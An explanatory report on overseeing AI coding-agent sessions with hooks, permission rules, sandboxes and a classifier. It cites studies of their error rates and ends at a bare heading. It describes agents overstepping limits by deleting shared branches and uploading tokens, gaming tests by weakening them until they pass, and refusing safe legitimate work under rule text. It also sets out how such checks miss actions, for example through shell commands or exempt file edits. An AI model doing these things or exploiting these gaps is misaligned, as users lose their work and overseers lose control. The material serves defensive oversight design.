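# How to divide the oversight of AI agent sessions between automated guardrails and human review

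## What an agent session is and when it can be checked

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are software functions that let it run a command, edit a file, search the web or send a message. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sampled close to a million actions that agents took through its public interface and found that nearly half were in software engineering, more than in any other field (*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, 2026). An agent works on real files and servers, so its mistakes can destroy work or leak passwords. Whoever deploys one has to decide which actions to check, when to check them, and whether a program or a person should do it.

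Suppose an engineer asks an agent to get a failing test suite to pass. The suite is a set of small programs that check whether the main program behaves as it should. She tells the agent not to change the secrets file, where the project keeps its passwords and access keys. The agent might edit that file anyway, because one test needs a key that is missing. It might delete a branch, a separate line of work, from the remote server she shares with her colleagues. Or, if she gives it the same job every week, it might weaken the tests a little more each time, until they pass no matter what the code does.

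### The agent cycle

The model only produces text. Some of that text is a tool call, which is a request to do something outside the text, such as run the tests. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, carries out the tool call and adds the result to what the model reads next. The model then either makes another tool call or writes a closing message, which ends the cycle. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works the same way.

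Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* traces a short session on a task much like the engineer's. The model first calls a tool to run the tests, and the harness returns three failures. The model then calls tools to read the source file and the matching test file. In its third response, it edits the source file and reruns the tests, and all three now pass. Its fourth response contains no tool call, only a sentence reporting the fix, so the harness stops. The session has five tool calls, one of which changes a file.

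An agent session is one continuous run of this kind, from the first instruction to the last action, and many are far longer. Bolin points out that a model can make hundreds of tool calls before it hands control back to the user, and Anthropic's development kit sets no default limit on the number of passes or the cost. Still, Anthropic found that the median stretch of unattended work in Claude Code was about 45 seconds in the months around the start of 2026, while the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes by early January, up from under 25 minutes in the autumn.

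Those figures come from interactive use, with a person at the keyboard. *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting* (Blahunka, 2026) describes a night when Claude Code agents built eleven features of a phone app over 14.6 hours. A managing agent approved each plan, two other models reviewed each change, and the managing agent merged the result. This routine required no human decisions.

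Length matters for oversight partly because instructions can be lost during a long session. A model can take in only so much text at once, and when a session nears that limit, the harness replaces the older part with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may not survive this. An instruction typed once at the start, such as "Do not change the secrets file", could therefore be lost. Anthropic advises developers to put lasting rules in a project file that the harness sends with every request. This keeps the rules in the model's context, but the model can still fail to follow them. A check that runs in the harness does not depend on the model's memory.

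The harness also keeps a record of the session, called the session log, which any later check relies on. Claude Code, for example, writes every message, tool call and result to a plain text file on the user's machine, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. The log has gaps because an agent can hand part of its task to a second agent, called a subagent, and only the subagent's final answer returns to the main conversation. A reviewer who reads only the main conversation will miss every command the subagent ran.

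### Four causes of dangerous action

Why would an agent do any of the things the engineer fears? Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* distinguishes four causes:

- **Overeager behaviour.** The agent understands the goal and is trying to help, but takes a step the user would not have approved, such as using a password it happened to find.
- **Honest mistakes.** The agent misjudges what its action will affect, for instance by taking a shared branch for its own.
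- **Planted instructions.** Text that an attacker has put in a file, web page or tool result diverts the agent from the user's task (the usual name is prompt injection).
- **A model pursuing its own goal.** Anthropic reported, when it published the list, that it did not currently see this in practice, though it tests every model it releases for it.

Any of the four can cause misaligned behaviour in the broad sense, meaning action that departs from what the responsible people intended or allowed. Anthropic uses "misaligned" only for the last.

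Anthropic's internal incident log describes one agent that deleted remote branches after misinterpreting an instruction, another that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third that tried to alter the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness, although the first could pass for an honest mistake, and overeagerness and honest mistakes will often be hard to tell apart from the outside. Overeager steps are hard to catch in any case, because there is no hostile reasoning to find. The agent is solving the problem sensibly but has gone beyond what the user authorised.

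The cause of an action hardly matters for a check that blocks it, because a deleted branch is gone whatever led to the deletion, and Anthropic blocks the action in all four cases. The cause matters more for preventing the next incident. Narrower access rights may be enough if the agent mistook a shared branch for its own, but if it obeyed an instruction planted in a file, the next session can still read that file.

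### Where a check can act

Someone can place a check at four moments. A later check is based on more information but can stop less.

| When the check runs | Information available | What it can still prevent |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Before a tool call | The proposed action and the session so far | The action itself |
| After the result | The above, plus what the tool returned | The next action |
| At the end of the session | The whole log and the final state of the files | Use of the finished work |
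| Across many sessions | A series of logs and changes | A repeat in later sessions |

A guardrail is an automated check that can stop a tool call before it runs. One common way to build a guardrail is with a hook, a script that the harness runs at a fixed point in the session. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, a hook placed before a tool call receives the tool's name and exact inputs, and can refuse the call. This works well for the secrets file, because the inputs of an edit include the file's path, which a very simple rule can recognise.

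The deletion of the remote branch is harder to check. The command is just as visible, but it doesn't show whether the engineer wanted the deletion, so a check has to compare it with what she asked for. A classifier, a second model that decides whether a proposed action may run, can attempt that comparison. The weakened test is even harder to catch at this point, because editing a test file is ordinary work in a session about tests.

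Once the tool has run, a hook can no longer block it, but the hook can still report a problem to the model. A hook that fires after a batch of tool calls can also stop the cycle before the model's next step. These responses are more useful when someone can undo the action. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the engineer can restore her secrets file. It doesn't save copies of remote databases or deployed services, and Anthropic relies on checks before the call to protect those.

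Irreversible actions seem to be uncommon. In Anthropic's sample, 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 calls per million. A typical example is sending an email to a customer. The figure is a Claude model's estimate, and for privacy reasons the researchers could not check the model's judgements by hand against the underlying data.

Checking a tool's result can prevent harm from planted instructions, though it comes too late to prevent other harms. Planted instructions reach the agent inside tool results, so a check that reads each result before the model does runs before they can do harm. Claude Code's auto mode, which uses a classifier for approvals, also screens results this way and attaches a warning to suspicious ones.

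When the agent reports that it has finished, a hook can still keep it from stopping and send it back to work, but once the session has closed, a hook can only report. The point when the agent reports that it has finished is a good time to check the files themselves, because a check attached to the editing tools misses any file that the agent changed through a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). For anyone who needs to see every change, Anthropic suggests scanning the project's files each time the agent finishes responding. In the engineer's case, such a scan would find an altered secrets file however the agent had altered it. The scan would happen after the change but before she had merged or shipped the work.

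A check at the end should cover the steps as well as the outcome. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of methods for recording what agents do, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that even a correct final answer does not show whether the tool calls behind it were justified. An agent can truthfully report "All tests pass" if it repaired the code, if it changed the tests so that they check almost nothing, or if it repaired the code but deleted a colleague's branch on the way. The log shows which of these happened, provided that it is intact. Claude Code's log is stored on the same machine where the agent can run any command its user could, and Wang and colleagues found little reporting of logs built to reveal tampering. Keeping a copy where the agent cannot reach it is a sensible precaution.

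Some behaviour is visible only when someone compares sessions. One example is drift, a gradual change in which no single step looks wrong. An agent might loosen a numerical tolerance one week, skip a slow test the next, and remove a check that "always fails" the week after. Each change looks like a plausible repair in its own session's log, but together they weaken the test suite. Comparing sessions happens too late to prevent these edits, though the engineer can restore the old tests from version control and change the agent's instructions before the next run.

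Comparing sessions matters more as agents come to run without a fixed end. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes agents that start on a timer or an incoming event, do some work, save information about what happened and then wait for the next event. The next session reads what the previous one saved, so an error can carry over. Whoever runs the harness is best placed to track such errors. Anthropic, as the model supplier, had no reliable way to group its customers' separate requests into sessions and had to judge each tool call in isolation. A company that wants to detect drift in its agents therefore cannot count on its model supplier and needs to keep its own logs that link one week's run to the next.

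### False negatives and false positives

Any check will sometimes be wrong. Its false negative rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks.

Suppose the engineer's agents make 1,000 tool calls in a week, of which 10 are dangerous and 990 harmless. A guardrail blocks 8 of the dangerous calls and misses 2, so its false negative rate is 2/10, or 20%. It also blocks 5 of the harmless calls, which gives a false positive rate of 5/990, or about 0.5%.

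Although the second figure is small, 5 of the guardrail's 13 blocks were mistaken, which is more than a third. If only one call in the thousand had been dangerous, at least five in six blocks would have been false alarms at the same false positive rate. Mistaken blocks also add up in long sessions. At a rate of 0.5%, a session with 300 harmless tool calls will have an average of 1.5 mistaken blocks. This is tolerable if the agent can find another route, but disruptive if each block stops the work until a person arrives.

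Making a check stricter so that it misses fewer dangerous actions usually makes it block more harmless ones. The false negative rate is also harder to measure than the false positive rate, because harmless actions are common, while a dangerous one has to occur in a real session and be noticed before it can be counted. Anthropic tested its classifier on 10,000 ordinary tool calls from its own staff but had only 52 real overeager actions. With 52 cases, one extra miss raises the false negative rate by almost two percentage points, so a published false negative rate is best read alongside the number of cases behind it.

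Both rates can be measured only if someone can label each action as dangerous or harmless. That is possible for the secrets file, and for the remote branch if the person labelling it knows something about what the engineer asked for. It doesn't work for the tests that get weaker every week, because no single edit is clearly dangerous. A guardrail could therefore score perfectly on both rates while the test suite keeps getting worse.

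## Writing rules that block commands and file changes

"Do not change the secrets file" is an easy instruction to turn into a guardrail. In Claude Code, the engineer can do this with a short hook script. Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* provides an example that shows how a blocking rule works and how a simple rule can block the wrong file or miss one that matters.

### How a hook blocks a tool call

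The engineer registers the hook in a settings file by entering an event, a matcher and a command. The event determines when the hook runs, and `PreToolUse` runs it just before a tool call. The matcher selects tools by name, so `Edit|Write` selects the two tools that Claude Code mainly uses to change files. The command starts the script.

Suppose the agent now tries to add a missing key to `.env`, the usual name for a project's secrets file. The harness finds that the event and the tool name match the hook, and it starts the script. It passes the script a description of the call in JSON, a text format for structured data. Shortened, the description might look like this:

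```json
{
  "session_id": "weekly-tests-14",
  "hook_event_name": "PreToolUse",
  "tool_name": "Edit",
  "tool_input": { "file_path": "/home/ana/shop/.env" }
}
```

The script reads the path and returns an exit code, a number that every program returns when it ends. If the code is 2, the harness blocks the edit and sends the script's error text to the agent, which can then change its approach. Useful error text therefore includes a next step, such as "Ask the user to add the key."

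Exit code 0 means only that the script does not block the call. The call still has to pass the permission rules, and the user may still get a prompt. For finer control, a script can exit with 0 and print a decision: `deny`, `ask` (which asks the user to approve the call) or `allow` (which skips the usual prompt). If several hooks match the same call, they all run and the strictest decision applies. The engineer can therefore add a hook that only records commands without weakening the one that blocks them.

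According to Anthropic, hooks in settings files also run inside subagents, and the hook's script receives the subagent's identifier along with the call. Hooks therefore also cover commands that don't appear in the main conversation.

A block applies in every permission mode, even the one that skips all approval prompts. The one exception involves mods, which are plugins whose code runs inside Claude Code. A mod can approve a call that a hook has blocked, but only where no organisation manages the settings and the user has not logged in through a Team or Enterprise plan.

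Other products also offer hooks. For example, *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) used the hooks in Pi, another harness, to test which actions different kinds of control can check.

### The file-protection script

Anthropic's script contains three patterns: `.env`, `package-lock.json` and `.git/`. The file `package-lock.json` records the exact version of every library that a JavaScript project uses, and `.git/` is the folder where the version control system Git keeps the project's history. The script blocks an edit if any of these patterns appears anywhere in the file's path. That produces some surprising results:

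| File the agent tries to edit | Pattern found | Result |
| :- | :- | :- |
| `.env` | `.env` | Correct block |
| `src/config.environment.ts` | `.env` | Wrong block of ordinary source code |
| `.env.example` | `.env` | Usually a wrong block, as this is a template without real keys |
| `.git/config` | `.git/` | Correct block |
| `.github/workflows/test.yml` | None | No block, which may be a gap |

A rule that blocks any path containing `.env` also blocks `config.environment.ts`. A rule for `.git/` misses the folder `.github/`, which has an "h" where the pattern has a slash. This gap matters because the files in `.github/workflows/` determine which tests run automatically on GitHub, so an agent trying to get a test suite to pass could switch off a failing test there.

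Both errors come from searching for a piece of text instead of comparing whole file and folder names. The engineer could replace the search with this:

```bash
case "/$FILE_PATH" in
  */.env | */package-lock.json | */.git/* | */.github/workflows/*)
    echo "$FILE_PATH is protected. Ask the user to change it." >&2
    exit 2 ;;
esac
```

This version blocks a file named exactly `.env` in any folder, and everything inside `.git/` and `.github/workflows/`. It allows `config.environment.ts` and `.env.example`. It also allows `.env.production`, which the original script would have blocked, so a project with such a file needs another entry. Narrowing a pattern removes false positives but can add false negatives, so it helps to list the project's real file names before choosing a pattern.

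### File changes made by shell commands

Even a perfect list protects files only from the tools that the matcher selects. Shell commands go through the `Bash` tool, so a hook that matches only `Edit|Write` doesn't run for them. For example, when an agent installs a library with npm, the JavaScript package manager, npm rewrites `package-lock.json` without triggering the hook. Developers want npm to update that file, though they don't want anyone to edit it by hand. But the same gap is a problem for `.env`, because a set-up script could overwrite the engineer's keys without triggering the hook.

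Adding `Bash` to the matcher doesn't solve this. The script looks for a file path, but a shell call contains a command, so the script finds nothing to compare and exits with 0.

To check each call, Anthropic suggests a script that uses Git to list changed files. By default, Git leaves out ignored files, and most projects ignore `.env` so that nobody uploads it by accident. The `FileChanged` event suits this file better because it fires when a named file changes on disk, whatever program changed it. The hook runs after the change, so it can alert the engineer but can't protect the file. She needs a permission rule or a sandbox to prevent the change.

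### Instructions, permission rules and sandboxes

A written instruction in the project file (`CLAUDE.md` in Claude Code) works only if the model follows it, but it can express rules that no pattern can, such as "Do not weaken a test to make it pass."

A permission rule is a line in the settings that the harness enforces. The harness checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. Anthropic points out that a broad deny rule therefore can't have exceptions in the allow list. If the engineer denies every command that begins with `aws`, Amazon's cloud tool, a rule that allows a harmless `aws` command has no effect.

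A deny rule on edits to `.env` covers more than the hook does. It applies to the built-in editing tools, common shell commands that name the file, and shell output redirected into it, but not to programs that open the file themselves. Rules on commands have a similar limit because they match the text of the command. They cover the form the agent usually writes, and Anthropic warns against treating them as a security boundary around the program.

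A sandbox is an operating-system restriction on shell commands and every program they start. It limits which files and network addresses they can reach, however the agent words the command. It doesn't cover the built-in file tools, so the engineer also needs a deny rule. The University of Vermont tells its users that they can widen what the sandbox lets commands read, but can't override an administrator's deny rule. It recommends the administrator's rule for paths that the agent should never touch. According to course slides from UT Austin, OpenAI's Codex has the same two layers, with a sandbox setting and a separate approval policy.

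Sandboxes also reduce interruptions. By default, Claude Code runs most sandboxed commands without asking, although a specific ask rule, such as one for `git push`, still triggers a prompt. But a sandbox can't stop a harmful action that its rules permit. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sends out a customer database over a network connection the sandbox allows. Deleting a remote branch is a similar case, because it uses the same connection to the same server as an ordinary code upload.

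| Measure | What enforces it | What it covers | Upkeep | How it can fail |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Written instruction | Nothing outside the model | Anything the engineer can describe | A few sentences | The model doesn't follow it |
| Permission rule | The harness | Tools, file paths and command text | One line per rule | The pattern doesn't match the call |
| Hook | The harness, using the engineer's script | Any test that a program can make on the call | A program to test and maintain | The script crashes and the call goes ahead |
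| Sandbox | The operating system | Files and network access for shell commands | Lists of permitted folders and addresses | A command runs outside the sandbox because someone excluded it |

Permission rules and sandboxes take work that is not always obvious from the settings file. A permission rule is short but easy to get wrong. For example, Claude Code accepts a rule such as `Write(docs/**)` but never applies it to a file, because it checks file changes only against `Edit` rules. Allow rules also tend to accumulate as users save them from prompts. Someone has to adjust a sandbox whenever a build requires a new folder or server.

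### When the check itself fails

By default, a broken hook lets the call through. If the script crashes, or never starts because its path is mistyped in the settings, Claude Code shows an error notice and continues. The same happens if the script exceeds its time limit, which is ten minutes by default. Exit code 1 doesn't block the call either, though engineers may use it out of habit because programs conventionally report failure that way.

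Recent versions of Claude Code offer a setting for this, `onFailure: "block"`, which blocks the call when the hook fails, but it doesn't catch every fault. Anthropic's file-protection script uses a program called `jq` to extract the path. If `jq` is missing, the script gets an empty path, finds no match and exits with 0. The harness treats that as a success, so `onFailure` has no effect and the edit goes ahead. Adding a line to the script that exits with 2 whenever the path is empty fixes this, since a call to `Edit` or `Write` should always include a path.

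If a rule blocks on failure, one fault in its script stops every file edit until somebody repairs it. That is reasonable for protecting a secrets file while the engineer is at her desk, but overnight it could mean hours of lost work. Yang's *AgentTrust* is a system of 170 rules that checks each action before it runs. If any part of the check fails, the system marks the action for review by a person or a second policy instead of allowing or blocking it. Yang wrote 13 tests to confirm this. The rules gave the expected verdict in 95.0% of 300 scenarios, but Yang also built the scenarios, and the figure doesn't separate missed dangers from wrong blocks.

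A project's own settings can also disable hooks, and a hook script stored in the project can be edited like any other file. An organisation can prevent this by placing its hooks in managed settings, which users and projects can't override. An engineer working alone can at least add the `.claude/` folder, which contains the project's settings and scripts, to her list of protected paths.

### Which actions a control actually checks

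To measure how much of an agent's activity such controls cover, Toyoda and colleagues listed 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, from a request to a remote tool server to a background process that keeps running after its tool call has returned. They also defined eight set-ups. One has no control, and the others place the control in a gateway (a separate program that inspects traffic between the harness and its tool servers), inside the harness, or in the kernel, the core of the operating system.

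For each set-up, they replayed the same 15 actions through a real harness with no live model, so every run was identical. A separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened on the machine. An action counted as checked if the control had made a decision about it, and as bypassed if it took effect without one. It counted as prevented if something outside the policy, such as a block on network traffic, stopped it.

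Seven of the 15 actions were calls to tool servers. The other eight were file writes, new processes, direct network connections and uses of credentials. The set-up that combined Pi's permission checks with a gateway made a decision on all seven tool-server calls and on none of the other eight actions. The kernel control, a research system called ActPlane, checked seven of those eight and blocked one, but missed one network action and all seven tool-server calls. Together the two set-ups would have covered 14 of the 15 actions, though Toyoda and colleagues ran them separately.

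A control with wider reach has less information. A check in the harness receives the tool's name, its inputs and the context of the session. A kernel control has only low-level facts, such as which program opened which file, and it also picks up activity unrelated to the agent. Toyoda and colleagues therefore recommend combining controls at different layers. An engineer would use a hook or deny rule for the agent's own tools and a sandbox for everything that shell commands start.

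The 15 measured actions used only four of the 15 paths, and the results for the other 11 come from analysis of the designs. The experiments didn't include Claude Code. A `PreToolUse` hook in Claude Code receives each `Edit` call before the file changes, although Toyoda and colleagues give its editing tools as an example of operations that bypass checks in the harness. A fair reading is that a harness can check the requests that pass through it, but not what a tool or program then does on its own. "Checked" also means only that a control made a decision, which could still be wrong.

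Before each measurement, they sent an action that the policy should deny, and they continued only after the control had blocked it and recorded the denial. The engineer can copy this step by asking the agent to add a comment to `.env` and confirming that the edit fails.

### Guardrails that are only text

People usually write blocking rules by imagining what could go wrong or in response to an incident. In *AGENTGUARD*, Dai and Wang (2026) derived theirs from 461 records of runs in which coding agents misbehaved. For each run they identified the faulty action, its context and its result, and turned these into a conditional rule. They then merged overlapping rules until 15 remained.

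Each rule has up to five parts: when it applies, what not to do, any exception, what to do instead, and the stage of work it belongs to. One example fits the engineer's test suite. When a task requires a repair to the source code and a test exposes the fault, the agent must not change the test to make it pass, unless the task explicitly asks for a corrected test. It should repair the code and run the test again.

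The rules that Dai and Wang call guardrails are, in this report's terms, written instructions. The agent receives the relevant rules as text before it acts, but the harness doesn't intercept any action to enforce them. The experiment therefore measures how much good instructions can achieve.

Dai and Wang tested the rules on 100 tasks they had not used to derive them. Each task contained one planted problem, such as an unsafe request or a missing file. Claude Code, running the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, attempted each task three times with the rules and three times without, for a total of 600 runs. Three reviewers judged every run independently and then settled their disagreements together.

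| Share of 300 runs | Without the rules | With the rules |
| :- | :- | :- |
| At least one abnormal action | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| Planted problem handled correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% |
| All feasible legitimate work completed | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| Legitimate work refused or abandoned | 0% | 19.3% |
| Full success | 21.7% | 35.0% |

The rules prevented a great deal of bad behaviour and raised the cost per run by about 2.5%. The reviewers agreed closely before they compared notes, but they could tell which runs had used the rules because the text appeared in the logs. That may have influenced their judgements, though reviewer bias alone is unlikely to explain a fall from 207 abnormal runs to 80. The fall in completed legitimate work could be due to chance, but the refusals could not. In 58 runs the agent gave up on work it could safely have done, so text can cause wrong blocks too.

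The percentages wouldn't carry over to ordinary use, where most tasks have no planted problem. All the test runs also used the same software project, and a stronger model might follow the rules more reliably. Dai and Wang didn't test the same rules as hooks, so the experiment can't show how much enforcing them would have helped. But more than a quarter of the runs with the rules still went wrong, so instructions alone aren't enough to prevent an act that must never happen.

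### Choosing what to block

A blocking rule works best when the engineer can name the forbidden act in advance, the act is visible in the tool call, and a wrong block does little harm. She can test a proposed rule against these conditions in five steps.

1. **Write the act as a tool and an input.** "Be careful with passwords" isn't specific enough. "No edits to a file named `.env`" is. The exception in Dai and Wang's format is a helpful test here. If the rule needs no exception, or only one that a script can recognise from the call, it can become a hook. If the exception depends on what the user asked for, the rule needs a person or a classifier.
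2. **List the other ways the same change could happen.** For `.env` these include shell commands and programs that the agent starts. Each one needs its own cover, such as a sandbox, or a decision to accept the gap and scan the file at the end of the session.
3. **Measure how often the rule would fire.** For a week, the hook can write each match to a file and exit with 0. If most of the matches turn out to be legitimate work, the pattern is too broad.
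4. **Choose the simplest measure that covers the act.** A permission rule is enough for a fixed path or tool. A hook is worth its upkeep when the decision needs logic that a permission rule can't express, or when the agent needs an explanation of what to do instead.
5. **Decide what happens on failure, then test the rule.** The tests should include a forbidden file, a harmless file with a similar name, and a deliberately broken script. They are worth repeating after each update to the harness.

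The secrets file passes easily, and a wrong block costs the engineer only a minute.

Branch deletion is harder to handle, because a flat ban would also block the deletions she has asked for. An ask rule on `git push` lets her decide, but it prompts her on every push. For branches that nobody should ever delete, she can set the Git server to reject deletion requests from any program.

The weakened tests are the hardest of the three to block with a rule. She could block every edit to the test folder while the agent repairs source code, which would hardly interfere with the repair because the agent has no need to change the tests. But the same rule would also stop the agent from writing new tests when she wants them. If the agent's task includes editing tests, a pattern can't distinguish an improved test from a weakened one, and there are formal limits on what any automated check can decide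 at run time. She then needs a check that can compare the edit with what she asked for.

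## Using a second model to judge whether an action was authorised

Suppose the engineer's agent is about to run `git push origin --delete login-old`, which deletes that branch from the shared server. In one session she wrote, "I merged login-old yesterday, so delete it from the server." In another she wrote, "Clean up the old branches," and the branch belongs to a colleague. The command is the same in both sessions, so a rule that checks only the command will be wrong in one of them.

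The difference lies in what she asked for, and requests often don't make that clear. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested coding agents on 69 operations tasks, such as deleting a branch or rolling back a release. They wrote 32 versions of each request, varying how clearly it stated the action and its object, and how far a mistake could spread. The agents ran without approval prompts and tended to guess when a request was vague. In the runs where an agent acted, it changed the wrong object or went further than the task required between 55.8% and 67.8% of the time, depending on the agent and the model.

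According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code's auto mode replaces routine approval prompts with a classifier and became the default on individual and team plans in August 2026.

### Which actions reach the classifier

Auto mode doesn't send every tool call to the classifier. Anthropic sorts the calls into three tiers:

| Tier | Tool calls | What happens |
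| :- | :- | :- |
| 1 | Reading and searching, and calls that the user's own allow rules cover | The call runs |
| 2 | File edits inside the project folder | The call runs, because version control can show and undo the change |
| 3 | Everything else, including shell commands, web requests, outside services and new subagents | The classifier decides |

The user's deny and ask rules still apply first. When auto mode starts, the harness sets aside allow rules broad enough to let any code run, such as one that approves every Python command. Otherwise, the commands that can do the most damage would never reach the classifier. Narrow rules such as `Bash(npm test)` stay in force. Anthropic warns that even a narrow rule can let a harmful argument through, and offers the `classifyAllShell` setting, which sends almost all shell commands to the classifier.

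The remote branch falls in the third tier. The secrets file falls in the second unless it is on Claude Code's list of protected paths, so the engineer should keep her deny rule. Edits to the tests also fall in the second tier. One of the classifier's default rules forbids switching off a test that guards security, but ordinary edits to test files skip the classifier, so the rule presumably applies only when the agent makes the change through a shell command or commits it.

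### How the classifier reaches a decision

The classifier is a Claude model with a long prompt. The fixed part of the prompt explains how to work out what an action would really do. For example, if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier has to judge the script's contents. The user can change the other parts, which list the trusted repositories and services, the actions to block, and the exceptions.

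Anthropic started with more than twenty block rules and has added many since. One current rule covers deleting a lasting resource that the agent didn't create in the session and the user didn't name. Under that rule, the agent should be allowed to delete `login-old` in the engineer's first session but not in her second.

According to Anthropic, the rules apply in a fixed order:

1. A hard deny rule blocks the action whatever the user has said. The built-in one covers sending private data to an outside destination.
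2. A soft deny rule blocks the action unless an exception or the user's own words clear it.
3. An allow rule makes an exception to a soft deny rule.
4. An explicit request clears any soft block that remains, provided it describes the exact action.

In the fourth step, the classifier checks whether the user authorised the action. "Clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force push, which overwrites the server's copy of a branch, but "force-push this branch" does. Anthropic says that to lift a block, the user has to name the specific thing that makes the action dangerous, so "you can force-push" isn't enough without the branch. An approval normally covers one action. The classifier also treats a stated limit, such as "don't push", as a reason to block until the user withdraws it. But it rereads the conversation on each check, so the limit is lost if the harness replaces that message with a summary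 that omits it.

The decision has two stages. In the first, the model outputs a single token, the smallest unit of text it can produce, for yes or no. It is instructed to err on the side of blocking. The call runs unless the model flags it. If it does, the same model gets the same input with a different final instruction, to reason before answering, and this second answer decides whether the call runs. This saves computation because most calls need only one output token and the second stage can reuse nearly all the processing from the first.

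If the classifier gives no usable answer, the harness blocks the call. A broken hook does the opposite by default.

### What happens after a block

The harness returns the refusal to the agent as the result of its tool call, with an instruction to find a safer approach and not to work around the block. In most sessions, the only reason now given is the name of the rule. The user can find the call in a list of recent blocks and approve it for another try. A mistaken block therefore usually results in one retry, and the session continues.

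After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and the harness asks the user to decide. If she approves the action, auto mode resumes. She can't change either threshold.

In an unattended session, the agent has nobody to ask. In March 2026, Anthropic ended such sessions when they reached a threshold. The current design blocks the action but lets the agent continue, so an agent working overnight can be blocked repeatedly without anyone knowing until morning. A team that wants to know sooner can use a `PermissionDenied` hook, which receives the exact input of each call the classifier refuses.

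Subagents need extra checks because the task the main agent gives them looks like a user's request. The classifier therefore checks the task before the subagent starts, each action while it runs, and its whole history when it finishes. If the last check finds a problem, the main agent still gets the subagent's report, with a warning at the top.

### Why the agent's explanations are left out

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the tool results and what the agent wrote about those calls.

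Anthropic removes the agent's own text from the classifier's input because it could persuade the classifier to allow the action. If the agent has wrongly concluded that a branch is its own, its text will probably include that claim, and the classifier might accept it. Tool results can contain planted instructions, and a classifier that never reads them is much harder to hijack. The classifier can often judge an action without them. If a web page contains an instruction to post the secrets file to some address, the classifier can recognise that the user never asked for the upload without seeing the page.

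The classifier did worse on overeager actions when Anthropic included the agent's messages and the tool results in its input. It missed the fewest dangerous actions when it saw only the tool calls, but it then blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

The chosen input leaves out facts that can matter to the classifier's decision. If the agent cancels job `abc123` and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked it up or made it up. It also can't determine from the name `login-old` who created the branch. Anthropic has since filled some of these gaps with facts that the harness collects itself. For instance, before a command that would discard unsaved work, the harness runs `git status` and gives the classifier the result. The classifier also receives the project's instruction file.

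### Anthropic's error rates

In March 2026 Anthropic published results for three sets of actions:

| | False positives on 10,000 real tool calls | False negatives on 52 real overeager actions | False negatives on 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cut the number of harmless calls blocked from about 850 to about 40, but it also cleared some dangerous actions that the first stage had stopped. With both stages, about 9 of the 52 overeager actions (17%) got through. The 17% is a loose estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%.

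The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The set therefore excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to catch. The synthetic leaks were attempts to send private data out, many of them disguised. Their miss rate may be lower because a leak is usually wrong whatever the user asked for, so the classifier has less need to interpret what the user consented to.

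In most of the missed overeager actions that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger, such as a force push or a deletion, but mistook something the user had said for permission. One user had said "Clean up the PR", meaning a pull request (a set of changes waiting for approval), which doesn't mention a force push. In other cases the user had approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt but found no fix that worked without causing too many other errors.

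### A test built from ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a far worse result from an independent test of auto mode. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, contains 128 requests to delete branches, cancel jobs on a shared cluster, restart services or delete stored files. The requests vary in precision, from "cancel the stale job job-dev-4812-a" to vague remarks about stale jobs in a range of ticket numbers. Half concern a low-impact environment and half a high-impact one, such as production. For each request, an answer key lists the objects the agent may change.

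Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted the tasks in isolated containers with imitation command-line tools. It tried 253 actions that would change something. Another Claude model compared each action with the answer key. A person checked 50 of those judgements and agreed with 44.

| Actions | Dangerous actions let through | Harmless actions blocked |
| :- | :- | :- |
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
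| The 160 that reached the classifier | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| The 93 exempt file edits | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

The exemption for file edits accounts for 51 of the 115 misses. When the agent couldn't find the expected command, it often opened a project file that listed the stored objects and edited the list directly. Anthropic exempts these edits because people can review them through version control. In many projects such an edit wouldn't take effect at once, because editing a list of jobs doesn't cancel any. The gap matters most where files define live infrastructure, because review is little help if a change to a running system takes effect at once.

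The exemption explains only a small part of the difference from Anthropic's 17%, because the miss rate is still 70.3% without the file edits. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the choice of cases. Each of Anthropic's 52 actions had already struck someone as going too far. In AmPermBench, the forbidden objects closely resemble the permitted ones, such as a colleague's job with the same ticket number. Ji and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test and say that its rates aren't comparable with those from ordinary work.

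The false positive rates differ for a similar reason. Most of Anthropic's 10,000 calls were routine, while half of the AmPermBench requests involved high-impact systems. The classifier blocked 34.8% of harmless actions in that half, compared with 9.2% in the other half. Its miss rate was only somewhat lower in the high-impact half, at 74.7% compared with 88.1%. The classifier seems to have responded more to how risky a command looked than to whether the user had authorised that particular target.

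The branch tasks are the closest to the engineer's problem. The classifier checked every command in these tasks and let through 17 of the 22 unauthorised actions. Across all four kinds of task, auto mode raised the share of tasks that the agent completed safely from 29.7% to 32.8%.

### Telling the classifier what the agent may touch

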